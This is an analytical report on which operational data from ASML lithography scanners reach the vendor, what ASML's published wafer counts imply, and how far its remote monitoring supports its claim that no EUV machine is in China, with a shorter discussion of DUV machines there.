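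EU law may give European fabs a stronger claim to the data. ACM's *Data sharing guidelines*, from the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, explain that the Data Act gives the user of a connected product a right to data generated by its use. The user can also ask the company that holds the data to share them with a third party, which must first agree terms with that company. A scanner seems to fit the general idea of a connected product. If the law applies, a fab that wanted to prove how it used a scanner could ask ASML to send its own copy of the data directly to an inspector. That copy would be more convincing than one from the fab, but the inspector would receive it this way only if the fab made the request.

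### What the vendors are known to receive

Most of the evidence that data reach vendors comes from examples of vendors using them. Berghuis's error data came from customers' sites, so ASML received at least some error records from the field. Liu's lot table may also have come from a customer's machine, but it is not clear evidence of routine collection. ASML also advertises a large database of performance benchmark studies, and software that can find lost productivity in a customer's fab. To compare fabs, ASML would probably need to know roughly how much work each fab's machines do.

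In the table, "vendor's server" means a server in the fab that runs the vendor's software. The third and fourth columns are partly inferred from how the systems work. The last column lists only documented examples, which may be old or limited to one vendor.

| Data | Where they arise | Who or what holds them in the fab | Routes that could carry them out | Do public sources show that the vendor receives them? |
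|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot and wafer counts | Scanner's counters and exposure log; the host supplies lot names | Scanner, host, MES, possibly the vendor's server | Scheduled downloads, web pages, screen viewing | Partly: Nikon saw machine use by day or week; ASML staff had a lot table of unclear origin |
| Job settings | Host or operator, with later corrections from process control | Host, scanner, process control software | File transfer, screen viewing, engineers on site | Partly: Nikon could identify recipe problems, but there is no evidence that it received whole recipes |
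| Reticle identifiers | Barcode or pod tag, with text the fab chose | Host, MES, scanner's reticle library | Log files, screen viewing, engineers on site | No: the known columns of ASML's lot table show only whether the reticle changed |
| Field-level dose and focus | Scanner's sensors and calculations | Scanner, Interface A clients, vendor's server | Log files, files handed over for a fault | Focus only, in Canon's study from the mid-2000s |
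| Alignment | Scanner's alignment sensor | Scanner, vendor's server, engineers' PCs | Log files, files handed over for a fault | Yes, for Nikon in 2009 |
| Overlay | Metrology tool, except in machine tests | Metrology database, process control software | Joint projects, engineers on site, the link to an ASML metrology tool | In joint projects, such as ASML's with SK hynix |
| Alarms | Scanner | Scanner, host, vendor's server | Scheduled downloads, screen viewing | Yes, for ASML and Nikon |
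| Component health | Sensors and counters inside the scanner | Scanner, vendor's server; the fab may not see all of it | Scheduled downloads, web pages, commands | Yes for Nikon; very likely for ASML and Canon |

A "no" in the last column is weak evidence that the data stay in the fab. For example, the files that ASML downloads every day could contain reticle names even if no public document mentions them. A "yes" may not apply to every fab, because one may send data that another keeps.

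The scanner's own copy may also be temporary. PDF Solutions suggests that fabs use its scheduler to move files from a machine to a central store and then delete the originals, so that the disk does not fill up and crash the machine. The older logs would then remain only in the fab's store and in any copy held by the vendor.

### Why fabs guard some data more than others

Component health data are the easiest to share. Data about a worn motor reveal little about the chips being made, and the fab benefits directly if the vendor replaces the motor before it fails. Alarms are similar, although repeated alignment errors on one product could reveal that the fab is having trouble with it.

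Job settings are more sensitive because they contain know-how. A fab may spend months finding the dose, focus and illumination that print a difficult layer well. The vendor's engineers also work with the fab's competitors, and could pass on a useful lesson without copying a file. Field-level errors and overlay can reveal how well the process works, and therefore something about yield. Even reticle names, combined with lot counts, could reveal how many products a fab makes and how its output is divided among them. If the fab makes chips to order, that information is confidential to its customers too.

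Fabs also have reasons to protect the counts. A competitor who knew a fab's run rate could estimate its capacity and perhaps its costs. CIOL, a technology news site, reported that guidelines on intellectual property in chipmaking equipment, published by an initiative of the SEMATECH consortium, listed run rates, recipes and equipment diagnostics as information to protect. The guidelines also called for removing all such information from a machine at the end of its life. If fabs follow this advice, someone who buys or inspects a retired scanner will not find its production history.

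A fab can't easily share data on component health while keeping its production secret, because parts wear out with use. Suppose a fab blocks the exposure log but lets the vendor read the laser's pulse counter, which rises by 200 million in a day. At the 31,000 pulses per wafer in the earlier example, that would be about 6,450 wafer passes. If the layers needed twice the dose and the pulse energy stayed the same, it would be about 3,230. The wafer-handling robot has to load every wafer once, so the vendor could narrow the range with a count of the robot's movements, which it has good reason to collect.

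## What has ASML shown that it can see of machines in the field?

ASML publishes some figures that it could calculate only with data from its customers' fabs. For its EUV scanners, it has given the total number of wafers its customers have exposed, the best daily output of a single machine, and the share of time that machines were ready for work. These figures are good evidence that counts of wafer passes reach ASML. In 2026, ASML made the broader claim to US officials that it can tell when any of its EUV machines is interrupted or loses its connection.

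### Counts of exposed wafers

The newest figures are for ASML's High NA EUV scanners, which had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures by mid-July 2026, according to van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026). Ten machines were running at four customers, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) attributes the total to Greet Storms, who heads High NA product management at ASML.

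The earlier totals don't quite match. ASML's annual report gives more than 400,000 for the end of 2025, while Malik's *The Future Of EUV* gives 500,000 for December 2025, based on an ASML conference paper. Both can be true, and the higher figure may include machines in ASML's own laboratory, but neither source explains the difference.

In a joint release with Intel's manufacturing business, ASML (2026) reported that the business had processed more than one million High NA wafers by September. Intel therefore probably accounts for most of the worldwide total. High NA machines have only four customers, so even a worldwide total reveals a good deal about the largest of them, which may be why ASML published this figure together with Intel.

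The figures for standard EUV machines are older but more detailed. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), gives a total of about 124 million wafers by the end of March 2023. The table shows the three years before that.

| Year | Wafers exposed by the end of the year, cumulative | Machines shipped by the end of the year, cumulative | Machines that exposed over 500,000 wafers during the year |
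|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 million | 85 | 1 |
| 2021 | 59 million | 127 | 15 |
| 2022 | 111 million | 181 | 51 |

In 2022, the machines exposed 111 − 59 = 52 million wafers. The 51 busiest machines, about a third of the total, exposed at least 51 × 500,000 = 25.5 million wafers, or roughly half. Many of the other machines were new, since ASML shipped 54 that year.

The slides also give records for single machines. In February 2022, an NXE:3600D became the first EUV scanner to expose more than 3,000 wafers in a day. In June, one averaged more than 2,900 a day over a week. Three thousand wafers a day is 125 an hour, compared with ASML's specification for this model of 160 an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm².

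### What ASML needs to know to publish these figures

For the worldwide total, ASML needs only a running count from each machine, which it could read a few times a year. The single-machine records require much more data. The slides plot the best one-day output and the best weekly average for every week from the start of 2018 to early 2023, so ASML must have had daily wafer counts from many individual machines over those five years to identify the best.

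The machines probably sent these counts to ASML over the remote connection, which ASML already uses for automatic performance monitoring. ASML could have asked its customers for the counts instead, but collecting them by hand every day would be tedious.

The availability figures suggest that ASML also knows when machines stop and for how long. Van Gerven reports that High NA machines were available 84% of the time in July 2026, and that ASML is aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term. To get there, it is trying to reduce planned downtime and unusually long interruptions. To tell these apart, it needs the reason for each stop as well as its length.

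ASML would not need the name of a lot, a reticle or a product to produce these figures or anything else it has published, though it may well have some of those names. A scanner that exposed 3,000 wafers in a day might have processed 120 full lots of one AI chip, a mixture of products for several customers, or the same test wafers repeatedly. Intel's total combines machine testing, research and the production of some layers of a processor, and the release does not separate them.

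The word "wafer" in ASML's totals has caused confusion. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) used an earlier version of those totals to estimate that machines averaged 904 wafers a day in the last quarter of 2022. That is fewer than 40 an hour, although the machines were rated at 120 to 180. Chen considered several explanations: the machines might often have been idle, they might have been under maintenance, fabs might have used much higher doses than those used to rate the machines, or ASML might have counted each wafer only once, however many layers the machines printed on it.

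ASML's figure of 52 million wafers in 2022 almost certainly counts wafer passes, so a wafer that goes through the machines several times is counted each time. If each wafer were counted only once, the figure would mean more than 4 million different wafers a month, while Chen cites an output of up to 150,000 a month for TSMC, the largest user of EUV. Adding up the machines' counters, which gives passes, is also far simpler than matching wafer identities across fabs.

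The other explanations are harder to separate. Chen worked out several ways the machines could have spent their time, all based on the same data. In one, they spent 20% of it on production, 20% on research and 60% idle, and fabs produced about 933,000 finished wafers a month. In another, they spent only 5.3% on production and 28% on research, and fabs produced about 247,000. The second case requires an average of 57 EUV exposures per finished wafer, which seems too many. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, so a total is a poor guide to production without the dose, the downtime and the number of test wafers.

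The number of wafers also depends on how many EUV layers each one needs. A SemiWiki article about an earlier ASML presentation put this at about 5 for memory chips, at least 10 for logic chips of the 5-nanometre generation, and about 20 for the 3-nanometre generation. A day's 3,000 passes would therefore be enough for about 600 memory wafers or 150 logic wafers of the 3-nanometre generation. ASML would need to know what the fab makes to tell which figure applies. It often knows this in general terms, because it sells the machines and helps to set them up.

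### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

The US has long opposed sales of EUV scanners to China, and ASML has never had permission to export one there. In spring 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's senior executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Bloomberg reported the meetings in June.

According to TechSpot's account of the Bloomberg report, several senior officials said anonymously that they believed ASML was not acting in good faith. They said they had evidence that ASML had shipped special transport equipment and other components for EUV machines to Chinese customers, but would not provide it because they considered it too sensitive. They did not say they had proof of a complete machine in China. Gore-Langton notes that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had such proof.

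ASML denied both accusations. It said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, the company wrote a document called "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" and circulated it in Washington. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, which lists 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in Chinese possession. According to the document, ASML's systems automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in an EUV machine, and customers need ASML's help to move one.

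Some people in the industry ridiculed the suspicion. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026), a newspaper article from Beijing, notes that an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs extensive installation, calibration and service. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* adds that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but it is still in the Netherlands.

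ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since repeated the company's position, saying that it knows the location and operating condition of every EUV machine. His interview was reported on 2 December by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). The article repeats the counts of 314 and 26 and mentions no new evidence from the US.

The officials' claim about transport equipment and components could be true even if no EUV scanner has ever been in China. Shipping those items might seriously breach export rules, but a fab couldn't print wafers with them. The claim about a complete machine is much less plausible, mainly because someone would have to install it and keep it working without ASML's engineers.

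### What the detection claim covers

To detect a loss of connectivity, ASML must have a connection to the scanner. Presumably each scanner sends data at regular intervals, and software at ASML raises an alert when the data stop arriving. Tom's Hardware's summary of the document says the machines communicate with ASML continuously. The words Bloomberg quoted are less specific and would fit a signal every second or every few hours.

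An alert does not show why a machine disconnected. The fab may have lost power, changed a firewall setting, started maintenance or blocked the connection on purpose. Interruptions are common, so ASML must deal with many alerts that have ordinary causes. If a tenth of the 314 machines were unavailable at a given moment, that would be about 31, though many of them would stay connected while engineers worked on them. Someone has to call or visit the fab to find out whether a disconnected machine is still there.

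The table applies the claim to several situations that might worry a government. The last column lists other possible evidence, which ASML may not hold.

| Situation | Would ASML's monitoring reveal it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fab disconnects a scanner and moves it | Yes, as a lost connection, if the claim is accurate | A visit to the fab; requests for help with the move |
| A connected scanner prints chips that an agreement forbids | No; the machine would appear to be working normally | Exposure logs matched with the fab's MES; inspection of reticles or wafers |
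| Someone rebuilds a decommissioned scanner | No, because its connection has already ended | Records of who received the parts |
| A scanner leaves the factory and never connects | No | Production and shipping records |
| Another company builds an EUV scanner | No | Intelligence; purchases of lenses, mirrors and lasers |

"Abnormal behavior" most likely refers to the machine's condition, such as a failing part, so it probably doesn't cover the second case. Printing a forbidden chip is normal behaviour for a scanner, because it adjusts its dose, focus and alignment in the same way whether the reticle holds the pattern of an AI accelerator or a phone processor.

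ASML's best evidence about a machine that never connected is its own count. It makes every EUV scanner, so it can in principle account for each serial number. AI Directory, a less established source than the others, reports Fouquet's statement that every machine is either in monitored use or has been dismantled and returned. A list accounting for every serial number would be far more convincing than a connectivity alert, because it would also include machines that are offline for legitimate reasons.

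The published numbers are not detailed enough to serve as that list. They cover 314 machines in use and 26 decommissioned ones, 340 in total, but ASML always has some machines in transit or being installed, as it did with three High NA systems in September. The scanner that SMIC bought doesn't belong in either count if it was never used. An auditor would want a separate entry for each of these, and for the machines in ASML's own laboratories.

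A rough estimate suggests that the total of 340 is plausible. ASML had shipped 190 machines of its main EUV models by the end of March 2023. At the 2022 rate of 54 a year, it would have shipped about 160 more in the next three years, for a total of roughly 350. This estimate is too rough to settle the dispute, which is over a single machine.

ASML also claims that customers need its help to move an EUV scanner. This claim is based on the difficulty of handling the machine, not on a data connection, so it would apply even to a scanner that had stopped sending data. But it is ASML's own description of its product, in a document written to persuade officials. None of these accounts includes an independent test of the monitoring or the count. A government could test both by choosing a few serial numbers at random, sending inspectors to those machines, and having a fab disconnect one without warning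 ASML.

### How far does this extend to DUV machines in China?

The document's claims are about EUV, but the ASML scanners that could print AI chips in China are DUV machines. Their number is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* quotes ASML's manager for China as saying, around the end of 2023, that the country had about 1,400 of the company's DUV lithography and metrology machines. ASML did not say how many of these were scanners.

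ASML probably receives data from at least some DUV machines. Its remote network supports all its equipment, and its staff have used a year of error data from immersion scanners at customers' sites. Neither fact is specific to China. A Chinese fab could have the same connection as a fab in Taiwan, a more restricted one, or none, and the fab would decide which. Chinese chipmakers have reason to be cautious, because a government could request data that reach ASML in the Netherlands.

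DUV scanners are also easier to lose track of. Independent dealers sell used ones, and universities run models that are decades old. ASML may help move many of these machines, but given the second-hand market, it probably doesn't supervise every move. Older machines may also have been installed before remote connections were common.

Some of the newer machines may not be running. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reported in October that China had apparently stockpiled hundreds of modern ASML lithography systems. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) describes buyers storing the machines in warehouses and purchasing up to 90 a year. A scanner in a warehouse processes no wafers and is not connected. ASML would know that it had shipped the machine, but it might not learn that a fab had started using it until the fab asked for help with installation or connected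 it.

Servicing is probably ASML's best source of information about DUV machines in China. A repair visit at least confirms where a scanner is and that the fab is using it. US officials say ASML has given technological support to SwaySure Technology, a Chinese company under US restrictions. TechSpot describes gaps in allied countries' controls on maintenance and support for such companies.

The Dutch government has mainly restricted sales. It tightened export controls on ASML's more advanced DUV machines from September 2023, and later that year it partly revoked a licence to ship two models to China. The US wants to restrict servicing too. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (August 2026) reported that ASML faced an almost complete ban on supplying and repairing lithography machines in China, including older DUV models.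 The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict the sale and later servicing of immersion DUV scanners.

ASML opposes the bill. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Reuters report that ASML's finance chief expects the bill to speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a large commercial interest in making this argument, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. But the argument also matters for what ASML can see in the field, because a scanner from a Chinese maker would send it no data.

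A ban on service would involve a similar trade-off. It would make Chinese fabs' scanners less reliable and might in time reduce the number of chips they print. But ASML's engineers would stop visiting, and the fabs would have little reason to keep a connection to ASML open. The machines could keep running for some time with stored parts and local engineers, and ASML would know much less about how many wafers they exposed.
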